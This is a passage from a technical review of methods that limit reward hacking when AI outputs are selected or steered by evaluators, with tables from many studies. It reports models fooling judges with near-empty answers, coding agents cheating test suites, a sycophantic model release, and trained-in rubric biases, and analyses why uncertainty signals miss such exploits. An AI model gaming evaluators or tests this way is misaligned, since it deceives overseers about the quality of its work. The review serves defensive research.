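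| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | **76.9%** |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | **84.5%** | 84.3% |

The best-of-N column uses whichever model's score, or unweighted sum of scores, worked best. That column already shows most of the improvement over a single sample, and the fitted weights add at most about 3 points. Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, got by far the largest weight for the two weakest writers, so much of the benefit probably comes from having a better model judge a weaker one's work.

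Wang and colleagues also show why adding scorers has limited value. Suppose each scorer compares two answers, and its evidence for the right one is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. One scorer is right 84% of the time, and four independent scorers together are right 98% of the time. If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four together are right 90% of the time, and even an unlimited number are right only 92% of the time.

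### Choosing a rule

The rules differ in what they need and in what they can respond to:

| Rule | Needed for each request | Needed in advance | Adapts to the prompt | Adapts to the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized score | An uncertainty or distance estimate, often from an extra model | Labels to set the penalty | No | Yes |
| Temperature set by a signal | An uncertainty or distance estimate | Labels to set the scale | Yes | No |
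| InferenceTimePessimism | Scores only | Labels to set β | To its scores | No |
| Random choice from the top | Scores only | Labels to set M | No | No |
| Best-of-Tails | Scores only | Unlabeled prompts for the pivot, labels for the temperature | To its scores | No |
| SLOP | Log-probabilities, and any extra models in the pool | Labels to fit the weights | No | Yes |

Every rule has at least one setting that a developer needs labels to choose well, so none of them replaces the audit. InferenceTimePessimism and Best-of-Tails, the two published rules that adjust to each prompt, do so without estimating the evaluator's error on that prompt. A natural next step is to set the temperature, $\beta$ or $M$ from ensemble disagreement or distance, but the experiments on these rules didn't test this.

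A good fixed rule can capture most of the benefit, as with limits on N. In the earlier example, the evaluator overrates the top 5% of outputs on half of the prompts and ranks perfectly on the other half. The best fixed N gave an average true reward of 0.76, and a perfect choice of N for each prompt gave 0.82. Always drawing 64 candidates and returning a random one of the top 13 gives 0.80 without any runtime signal. A perfect signal would raise that to 0.85 by allowing best-of-64 on the prompts where the evaluator is reliable and a choice from the top 16 on the others.

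## Adjusting tree search, diffusion guidance and activation steering step by step

Penalties, temperatures and limits on N act once, on finished candidates. Some systems instead apply the evaluator at every step of generation. A controller can then change the optimization pressure partway through an answer, but evaluator errors can also harm the answer at many more points.

Suppose a math solution has eight steps, and at each one the evaluator has a 5% chance of discarding every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. After all eight steps, only 66% of searches still have a path to the right answer. Optimization pressure also builds up across steps. A system that samples four versions of each step and keeps the best-scored one generates only as much text as four full solutions. But each choice can add log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, of divergence from the base model, so eight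 choices can add 5.1 nats. Best-of-N needs more than 400 full solutions to reach the same divergence.

### Search guided by scores for unfinished solutions

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-level beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. After each pruning, the search continued each surviving partial solution in eight ways. They tested a process reward model, which judges whether steps are correct, and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is right.

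When each method returned one solution, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. Search was behind at 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath at each difficulty level. The "unseen" columns give results when the training data excluded that level.

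| Evaluator and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, the outcome value model loses another 6 to 9 points when a level is left out of training, while the process reward model loses only 1 to 2. Difficulty has a much larger effect here than whether the level was in the training data.

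Comparing equal numbers of finished solutions favors beam search in one way, because search generates about eight times as much text to produce them. It also disadvantages search, because the 32 solutions from a beam search share many early steps and would cover fewer possibilities than 32 independent samples even if the pruning were random. Coverage is the right measure when a proof checker or test suite can pick out the right solution, but a user who receives one answer cares about accuracy.

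In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the evaluator at some step discarded every workable partial solution. Yu, Li and Wang then tried softer selection, drawing the survivors at random as in soft best-of-N. At a temperature of 10, the share of pruning steps that kept at least one workable solution rose by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on both unseen levels. The scores estimate a probability, so they should lie between 0 and 1, which makes the top candidate only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as the bottom one at that temperature. Almost ignoring the evaluator therefore kept a workable solution more often than following it did. The scores could still be useful, because a varied group of eight survivors is more likely to include a workable solution than eight similar ones.

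In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of the final answer instead. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model wrote the solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the steps. They also trained a second evaluator, starting from the same model, to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. Both evaluators were trained on MATH problems, so the other four tasks were outside their training data.

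| Method | MATH | Olympiad math | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 38.7% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 56.0% |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search, chance of success | 80.1% | 43.8% | 64.8% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | **81.1%** | **45.0%** | **70.3%** | **54.5%** | **64.5%** |

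Beam search guided by step correctness did worse than a single sample on three of the four unfamiliar tasks, even though it generated about 34 times as much text. On subsets of 100 problems, accuracy on MATH did not fall as the search grew, but it started to fall on Olympiad math at about five chains with five candidates each, and on science at about three chains with three candidates each.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the second evaluator learned from the same kind of problems and still helped on every task. It predicts the chance of success, while the first predicts whether a step is correct. A step that restates the problem is correct but makes no progress, so a search for correct steps can keep restating the problem without solving it. Multiplying the two scores in beam search gave an average accuracy of 53.6%, below the 58.7% for the chance of success alone.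 A developer whose search fails on a new task should therefore check what the evaluator predicts before adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

The method in the last row uses both scores but selects less greedily. The model proposes one next step at a time, and the system accepts it with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where $V$ is the estimated chance that the step is correct and $Q$ the estimated chance of eventual success. At $\alpha = 10$, it accepts a step about 35% of the time if $VQ$ is 0.9 and about 11% of the time if $VQ$ is 0.8. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favoring higher scores. The system generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. No step can become more than five times as likely as under the base model, which limits the damage from a bad score. But $\alpha$ is the same for every prompt, so the method reduces selection pressure in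 advance and doesn't respond to signs that the scores are unreliable.

The width of the search can also be adjusted. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, tested Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions and uses earlier scores to decide which branch to extend. Accuracy was highest with five branches per node and fell when the tree was wider. They attribute the drop to rare mistakes, because the highest-scoring wrong answer was usually one the model generated fewer than five times. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if most wrong samples have rare answers anyway, the top-scoring one will usually be rare too, even if the reward model is no more likely to overrate rare answers than common ones.

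One search method adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer, so a rare answer can't win on one inflated score. It also stops early when the samples mostly agree, and starts later rounds from promising partial solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, the method reached 76% accuracy, compared with 73% for beam search.

### Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search

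None of these methods estimates how reliable a particular score is. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this by scoring each step repeatedly with dropout and measuring the variance. In its motivating example, taken from a real beam search on a MATH problem, the process reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one, so ordinary search ranked the wrong step higher. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one.

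A pessimistic rule would handle this case easily. The standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.03, so subtracting anything more than 0.61 standard deviations from each score puts the correct step ahead. Song and colleagues use the uncertainty differently:

1. Score each partial solution seven times with dropout and take the average.
2. Flag the solution as uncertain if the variance exceeds 0.003. (The paper's formula applies this threshold to the standard deviation, but that would flag even the correct step in the example.)
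3. Score a flagged solution more times if its average, plus a bonus, is no more than 0.04 below the best unflagged average.
4. Divide the next round of continuations among all the partial solutions, in proportion to $e^{\bar R/0.2}$, where $\bar R$ is the average score.

In the example, the wrong step qualifies for more scoring. If its 0.85 came from a few lucky passes, extra passes will lower the score. If the evaluator gives the step 0.85 on average, extra passes will confirm the score, and the wrong step will receive 61% of the continuations. Song and colleagues describe their method as lowering the priority of such steps, but the variance has no effect on step 4. The correct step stays in the search, with 39% of the continuations, only because the division is soft.

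A second version replaces the fixed settings with a small neural network. At each step, this controller receives the average and maximum uncertainty among the candidates, statistics about their scores, the search depth and the remaining budget. It then sets the scoring and continuation budgets, the thresholds in steps 2 and 3, and the temperatures that control how each budget is spread over the candidates. Song and colleagues trained it on MATH problems with known answers, rewarding correct answers and slightly penalizing computation.

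Unlike the fixed version, the controller can select less greedily when uncertainty is high. Raising the temperature in step 4 from 0.2 to 1 would cut the wrong step's share from 61% to 52%. Song and colleagues report the controller's accuracy, but not whether it learned to select less greedily when uncertainty is high.

Their theory compares two ways of searching. For ordinary search over $T$ steps, they prove that expected accuracy falls by at least

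$$T\,\varepsilon\,\rho\,\Delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step has an unfamiliar candidate, $\rho$ is the chance that the evaluator then picks wrongly, and $\Delta$ is the smallest loss from a wrong pick. With ten steps, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the loss is 10 points. The uncertainty-aware search picks the candidate with the highest

$$\bar R_t(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{K_t}}$$

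where $\bar R_t(h)$ averages $K_t$ evaluations of candidate $h$ at step $t$. If $K_t$ grows in proportion to $t$, the loss grows only as $\varepsilon\sqrt{T \ln T}$.

The second term is meant to be a bonus for uncertainty, but it depends only on the step and the number of evaluations. It is the same for every candidate, so the rule picks the one with the highest average. The proof also assumes that the evaluator is unbiased, meaning that its average over dropout passes approaches the true reward. Under that assumption, the wrong step in the example would lose its lead after enough passes. The theorem therefore supports averaging out random errors but not favoring uncertain candidates, and averaging doesn't remove an error that every pass shares.

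In the actual method, the bonus matters in step 3, where only flagged solutions receive it. At the fifth step of a solution, the bonus is about 0.2, so a flagged solution can score 0.24 below the best unflagged one and still be reexamined.

The experiments covered 15 combinations of generating model and process reward model, with 4 to 256 candidate solutions. On MATH-500, the fixed version averaged 70.6%, the learned controller 72.4%, and DORA, the strongest competing method, 68.8%. (The paper's text gives 73.7% for the controller, but the individual results average 72.4%.) On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the controller averaged 17.4% and DORA 13.6%, a difference of about one problem.

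Turning off the uncertainty estimate in the fixed version lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.1 to 6.8 points in the three pairs tested. This overstates the estimate's value, because the version without it scored each partial solution only once and so also lost the benefit of averaging. The tests did not include a search that averages seven passes and ignores their variance. Those passes would be fairly quick, since generating one step takes as long as about 18 dropout passes.

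There is also little direct evidence that dropout variance tracks the evaluator's mistakes. Song and colleagues measured the variance on 50 problems for four pairs of models. They found higher variance and lower accuracy when the solutions came from a model unlike the ones that generated the evaluator's training data. With only four pairs, differences in the generating models' ability could explain much of the pattern.

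### When to evaluate more and when to search less

The idea of favoring uncertain options comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. It works there because playing an uncertain machine reveals what it pays, which corrects any overestimate. A deployed search gets no such correction, because continuing an uncertain step only produces more text for the same evaluator to score.

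More evaluation is worth the compute when it adds information that the first score lacked. Extra dropout passes average out the randomness of dropout. Running the code, or using an evaluator trained on different data, can also expose an error that the first evaluator makes every time. If the only evaluation available would repeat the same error, it is better to search less.

Another experiment by Yu, Li and Wang supports this. They completed each partial solution once and pruned using the same evaluator's score for the completed version. The share of pruning steps that kept a workable solution rose by 1.7 points on MATH and by 6.0 and 2.5 points on the two unseen levels. Nearly random selection had gained 6.1, 11.2 and 11.2 points. On GSM8K, where the evaluator was better, the two changes helped about equally.

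Pessimism can discard good steps when applied early. Song and colleagues also show a correct step with unusual wording that received a low score and a high variance. A pessimistic rule would discard it permanently, while their method might check it again. This suggests using optimism to decide which steps to check and pessimism to decide which to keep. In the example with scores of 0.85 and 0.76, the extra passes would make the wrong step's average score more precise but leave its variance near 0.032. The system could then subtract a penalty from the scores before dividing the continuations among the candidates, or raise the temperature if most candidates are uncertain.

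### Choosing the number of samples for each problem

A controller can also use a process reward model to set the budget before the search begins. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, start from the chance $p$ that a single sample is right. To have at least one right answer with probability $C$, a system needs about

$$N = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

samples. With $C = 0.99$, that is 7 samples if $p$ is 50% and 44 if it is 10%. They cap N at 64, which applies to any problem where $p$ is below about 7%.

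Off-the-shelf process reward models are too optimistic for this purpose. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the scores for one distilled reasoning model differed from its actual success rate by 0.51 on average. To correct this, Park and colleagues sampled many continuations of partial solutions to 500 MATH training problems and counted how often they succeeded. They then retrained the reward model to predict a range for the success rate instead of a single value, and the average gap fell to 0.07. To be safe, they use the 10th percentile of the predicted range as $p$.

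With the original scores, the formula almost always asked for a single sample, so the benefit of best-of-N disappeared. With calibrated scores, the results on MATH-500 were close to those of a fixed N:

| Generating model | One sample | Best of 64 | Calibrated N | Share of the 64 samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
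| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |

This saves computation, but it doesn't guard against a bad evaluator. The formula gives the number of samples needed for at least one to be right, and assumes that the evaluator will select it. The hardest problems get the most samples, but the evaluator may be least able to choose among them on those problems. Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving every hard problem the full budget may be optimistic, and mention abstaining or calling a stronger model as alternatives.

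Smaller budgets on easy problems may improve accuracy as well as save computation. Li, Cao and colleagues found that best-of-32 did worse than a majority vote on easy problems and better on hard ones. This need not conflict with the finding that search falls furthest behind on hard problems, because the baselines differ. The majority is usually wrong on a hard problem, so even a mediocre evaluator can improve on it. Repeated sampling is judged by coverage, which counts a problem as solved if even one of 32 answers is right.

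Park and colleagues' beam-search results are the best sign that cutting the budget can raise accuracy. With a distilled reasoning model based on Llama, a fixed beam search scored 70.2% on MATH-500, while a search that adjusted the number of continuations scored 85.4% while generating 40% as much. The four ordinary models gained at most 1 point. The fixed search may have exploited the evaluator's errors on the reasoning models' solutions, but the experiment doesn't establish that, since a better fixed budget might have worked just as well.

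### Guidance in diffusion models

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, guide a large image diffusion model with two small ones, an ordinary model and a copy of it trained to score well on some reward. At every step, they add the difference between the small models' predictions to the large model's prediction:

$$v^\star = v_{\text{large}} + w\,(v_{\text{trained}} - v_{\text{ordinary}})$$

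As the guidance strength $w$ increased from 0.5 to as much as 8, five of six quality measures rose to a peak and then fell, while the accuracy of text in the images reached a plateau. The measures of human preference and composition peaked at strengths between about 2 and 4.

Xie and colleagues call the decline over-optimization, but it isn't clearly reward hacking. One of the measures that fell was PickScore, the reward the small model had been trained to raise. If guidance reweighted images exactly as intended, the average PickScore could only rise with $w$. Its decline means that strong guidance had stopped optimizing even the proxy, probably because it pushed the images into states where the small models' predictions no longer make sense. Developers can detect this failure without labels by scoring images at several strengths, but detecting reward hacking still takes an audit. This method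 uses the same strength for every prompt, so it doesn't adjust to reliability or difficulty.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) sets the selection strength separately for each prompt. Its method, TrailMix, develops four images in parallel. At two points, it makes a rough preview of each finished image, and a judge scores the previews. It then resamples the four images with weights $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the preview's score, so that promising images are copied and others dropped. At the second point, the weights also correct for the earlier selection. The strength $\beta$ is the smallest value that raises the weighted average score to a target of 1.

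Suppose the first previews score 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and the target is 1. Their plain average is 0.8, and a strength of about 1.05 raises the weighted average to the target, giving the best image 42% of the weight. If the plain average were 1, the strength would be zero. If no preview reaches the target, TrailMix sets the strength by dividing the plain average's shortfall from the target by the variance of the scores. With scores of −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the shortfall is 1.25 and the variance is 0.0125, so the strength is 100 and the best image gets practically all the weight.

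TrailMix therefore responds to difficulty as measured by the judge's scores. It optimizes most strongly when every preview scores badly and the scores are close together, which is also when the judge's ranking is most likely to be noise. Stopping at a target does limit optimization on easy prompts, so the images stay more varied.

In a test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, evaluators separate from the judge measured how well the images matched their prompts. The adaptive strength scored 56.3 on GenEval and 61.4 on RareBench, which tests unusual objects and combinations, matching the best of three fixed strengths on each benchmark. The fixed strengths ranged from 54.9 to 56.3 on GenEval and from 60.0 to 61.4 on RareBench. The adaptive strength beat the most comparable fixed strength by about 1 point on one of the benchmarks. GenEval results kept improving as TrailMix and best-of-N developed more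 images in parallel, up to 64, so there was no visible reward hacking for an adaptive strength to prevent.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the evaluator's reliability. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few tokens at a time. To guide it, the system calculates how a small change in the probabilities for a blank would change the reward model's score. That calculation needs a smooth input, but text consists of separate tokens. One solution is to give the reward model a *soft* input, the average of all possible tokens' embeddings weighted by their probabilities, but the reward model was not trained on such blends. The alternative is a *hard* input, one sampled token, which gives a less accurate estimate of how to change the probabilities.

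EntRGi mixes the soft input with the hard token at each blank. The hard token's weight is the entropy of the language model's prediction for that blank, divided by the maximum possible entropy, $\ln K$ for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens. When the prediction is certain, the soft input is already close to a real token, but when the prediction is very uncertain, the hard token keeps the input closer to what the reward model was trained on.

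Dividing the entropy by its maximum weakens this protection. If the model is split evenly between two tokens, the soft input lies halfway between them, as far as it can get from both. The entropy is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the maximum for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is 11.9, so the hard token gets a weight of only 6%. The weight becomes large only when the prediction is spread over thousands of tokens.

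Of the three guidance methods, only EntRGi adapts to a cause of unreliable scores, namely inputs unlike the reward model's training data. But it adapts based on the generator's uncertainty, and the overall guidance scale stays fixed. If the reward model overrates a fluent, ordinary sentence, EntRGi will guide the text toward it at full strength.

### Steering activations when a probe fires

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, whereas guidance changes its outputs. Developers average the model's activations over examples with some behavior, such as exploiting a flaw in a test suite instead of solving the task, and over examples without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a *probe* measures how far a new activation lies along it. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations makes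 the behavior less likely.

Constant steering does this at every token, including in ordinary work, which can make the model less capable. *Activation capping* steps in only when the probe's reading passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - \max(0,\ v^\top h - \tau)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. With a threshold of 2, a reading of 5 drops to 2, and a reading of 1.5 doesn't change. Constant steering that subtracts 3 from every reading would also lower the 5 to 2, but it would push the 1.5 to −1.5, which may be far outside the normal range.

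The threshold sets the trade-off between reducing hacking and preserving capability, and false alarms add up over a long answer. If 1% of ordinary tokens exceed it independently, a 500-token reply has a 99% chance of at least one unnecessary change. Leaving 95% of such replies unchanged requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token, but a threshold that high will also miss weaker signs of hacking. Capping makes false alarms less harmful, because a reading just above the threshold causes only a tiny change.

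A probe for hacking also detects exploits by the generating model rather than errors by the evaluator. It can work when the model has learned to exploit its tests, since the exploit may leave a trace in the activations. In best-of-N, the model may make an ordinary mistake that the evaluator overrates, as with the long, tidy solution to the laundry problem. The probe wouldn't be expected to fire in that case, because the model isn't doing anything that resembles hacking.

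## Testing the signals on known cases of reward hacking

A signal can warn of a hack only if it responds to the reason the evaluator overrates the output. Most documented cases have one of three causes. *Extrapolation errors* happen when the evaluator scores outputs unlike any in its training data. *Learned biases* happen when the evaluator has learned from its training data to favor something other than quality. *Checker holes* happen when a fixed program, such as a test suite, accepts outputs that its author meant it to reject.

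Disagreement and distance are best suited to detecting extrapolation errors, where the training data does not determine the score and the output should be far from the reference set.

Both signals should stay low when evaluators have learned a bias from their training data. Suppose raters preferred the more flattering reply in 70% of 10,000 pairs. The standard error of that 70% is only about half a percentage point, so evaluators trained on the pairs will all reward flattery by similar amounts. Flattering replies also won't look unfamiliar, because the training pairs contain many of them.

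A test suite has no training data or learned weights, so a developer can't retrain it to build an ensemble, and running it again gives the same result. Its uncertainty is therefore undefined rather than low. A developer can write a second suite and compare the two, but disagreement between them reveals only hacks that one suite catches and the other misses.

The causes can also combine. For example, every member of an ensemble rewarded overlong Reddit summaries, possibly because the labels favored somewhat longer summaries and all the members extrapolated that preference too far.

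### Near-empty answers that fool judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The model in training ended up writing answers of fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

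They then tested ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. On GSM8K, "Thought process:" fooled Qwen2.5-72B 91% of the time, Llama-3-8B 88%, Llama-3-70B 87%, GPT-4o 21% and Claude 4 Sonnet 3%. Those judges are now old, and a 2026 audit of seven open judges found that the newest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially one of 14 such strings.

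The best evidence that this is an extrapolation error comes from a fix by Zhao and colleagues, who took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labeled them all as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judges almost never accepted the ten test strings, although none of those strings was in the added data. The error also depends on what else is in the judge's prompt. Removing the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt cut its average false-positive rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero, perhaps because the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own answer with the reference.

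Whether disagreement reveals the error depends on which judges a developer compares. The false-positive rates imply that Qwen2.5-72B and the two Llama models all accept "Thought process:" on at least 66% of GSM8K problems, so comparing those three would usually reveal no disagreement. Adding Claude 4 Sonnet would produce a split verdict on at least 63% of problems. Sampling one judge repeatedly is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason step by step and took the majority vote of five samples, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate over five datasets fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%. Because the test changed the prompt and added voting together, it can't separate their effects.

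A one-word answer to a math problem should be easy to flag by distance, or simply by length. A filter for improbable text is less promising, because *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found that probable text can also fool judges. The paper also confirmed that training the judge further on such text prevented the collapses seen with the original judge.

The chance that a search at runtime runs into these strings depends on how many candidates it samples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 responses to math problems from a small Qwen model, and only 19 fell into any of 14 families of hack. At that rate, 64 candidates would include at least one hack about 0.7% of the time, and 1,024 candidates about 11% of the time.

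Lyu and colleagues then raised the rates by adding varying amounts of the strings to the model's fine-tuning data, and trained the model against seven judges. To predict which string the model would exploit first, they multiplied how often it produced each string by how often the judge accepted that string, and called the product *exposure*. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the string with the highest exposure, which was also the string the judge accepted most often in only 6 of them. They also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were correct.

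In best-of-N, the expected number of accepted hacks among the candidates is N times the exposure, so an audit should measure both how often the generating model produces a hack and how often the evaluator accepts it. In training, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Something similar probably holds for search with a yes-or-no judge, because an accepted hack can at best tie with an accepted right answer, and on hard problems there may be no right answer among the candidates.

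### Biases that evaluators share

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

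OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a controlled comparison seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

OpenAI hasn't published uncertainty estimates for its reward models, so we can only predict how the signals would have behaved. Reward models trained on the same thumbs-up data should all give agreeable replies high scores, because users like them. A conformal guarantee calibrated on those ratings would also have been valid, but it would have covered only user approval.

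*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is the best source for a measured case of judges sharing an error. Yue and Vance trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

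The strict judges rejected many right answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% to 6% of the present-day capitals. These refusals were largely caused by 12 of the 750 training questions. When Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those 12, the refusal rate rose from 31% with none of them rejected to 97% with all of them rejected.

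Adding judges didn't help. The four judges came from four different labs, but when one rejected a right answer to a general-knowledge question, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. After training on the majority vote of five judges, the two models could no longer correctly name 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had named correctly before. These results are much stronger evidence than results from another ensemble trained on one dataset would be, because mixing evaluators from different developers is the usual remedy for shared errors.

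This case differs from ordinary reward hacking because the judges underrated good answers. The strict cutoff also exaggerates the error. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the cutoff was above 98%. A search that ranks answers by probability might still have chosen Rome.

Agreement among the model's own answers was a more reliable signal. Yue and Vance also trained each model without a judge, rewarding it for the answer that most of its 32 samples had given before training. The models then lost only 9% and 11% of the capitals. This supports falling back on a majority vote when evaluators may miss the same errors, at least for facts the model usually gets right.

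Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built the bias in themselves, which makes the true effect easier to see. A judge scored open-ended answers against a written rubric, and a second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, such as praise of the answer within the answer itself. The proxy reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

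where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. Evaluators that all add this bonus won't disagree because of it, but one without the bonus would reveal it.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with four kinds of bias on each of two tasks, instruction following and health advice. In six of the eight runs, the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. The hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Self-praise did the most damage. The model trained with this bias scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 when trained without it.

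Hacking began sooner when the irrelevant feature was more common in good answers relative to bad ones. For three biases on instruction following, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer, divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one, were 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, and hacking began at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. The order was the same for health advice. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern is a problem for runtime signals, because the biases that a model exploits soonest are also those whose telltale features appear in many good answers.

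### Agents that exploit tests

Coding agents can pass a test suite without solving the task, for instance by writing a function that returns an object that counts as equal to anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports such cheating outside training, in experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

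Suppose a system draws several programs and returns one that passes the tests. If 33% of the programs cheat and always pass, and 20% of the others are correct, then about 71% of the passing programs cheat. On an easier task, where 90% of the others are correct, about 35% of the passing programs cheat. Drawing more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't change the proportion of passing programs that cheat.

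Score shape and conformal abstention don't help much either, because all passing programs get the same score. The Hill estimator in Best-of-Tails divides by each top score's distance from the maximum, which is zero here, so it is undefined. A conformal rule based on the score alone can only accept every passing program or none of them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) studied 22 frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. At that rate, such a rule would have to reject every pass to limit errors to 10%.

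### What has been measured

The table lists these cases alongside others from earlier experiments. "Measured" means an experiment provides direct evidence, and "predicted" means the expectation follows from how the signal works.

| Cause and case | Arose in | Disagreement | Distance | Score shape | Conformal abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation: near-empty answers | Training | Measured: depends on the judges | Predicted: high | Untested | Predicted: misses strings absent from calibration |
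| Extrapolation: repetitive or off-topic replies | Training | Untested | Measured: high | Untested | Untested |
| Learned bias: flattery in GPT-4o | Training | Predicted: low | Predicted: low | Untested | Predicted: certifies user approval |
| Learned bias, probably: former-state capitals | Training | Measured: low | Predicted: low | Untested | Predicted: average hides the problem |
| Learned bias: rubric bonuses | Training | Predicted: low if shared | Untested | Untested | Predicted: works with clean labels |
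| Checker hole: agents exploiting tests | Training and use | Predicted: none within one suite | Untested | Predicted: undefined | Predicted: accepts every pass or none |
| Unclear: tidy but wrong math solutions | Best-of-N | Untested | Measured: high | Untested | Untested |
| Unclear: polished but wrong programs | Best-of-N | Untested | Untested | Measured: misleading | Untested |

Only five of the 32 cells hold a measurement, and no one has compared two signals on the same case. Only the last two cases come from best-of-N, and their cause is unclear.

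The training cases are only indirect evidence about search at runtime. Training changes the model so that a rare hack becomes common, whereas best-of-N can only choose among outputs the model already produces. But a deployed model may have learned to hack during training. A distance signal that uses the model's own samples as its reference set would then give the hack a low distance.

### Detectors that look for hacking directly

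A system can ask another model whether an output looks like a hack, instead of estimating the evaluator's reliability. This could work for outputs that exploit holes in a checker, which the usual signals do little to detect.

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and tested inexpensive language models as detectors, without further training. The test covered 5,021 outputs from six of the datasets. These are the results for the five models tested on all six, where a false alarm means flagging an honest output:

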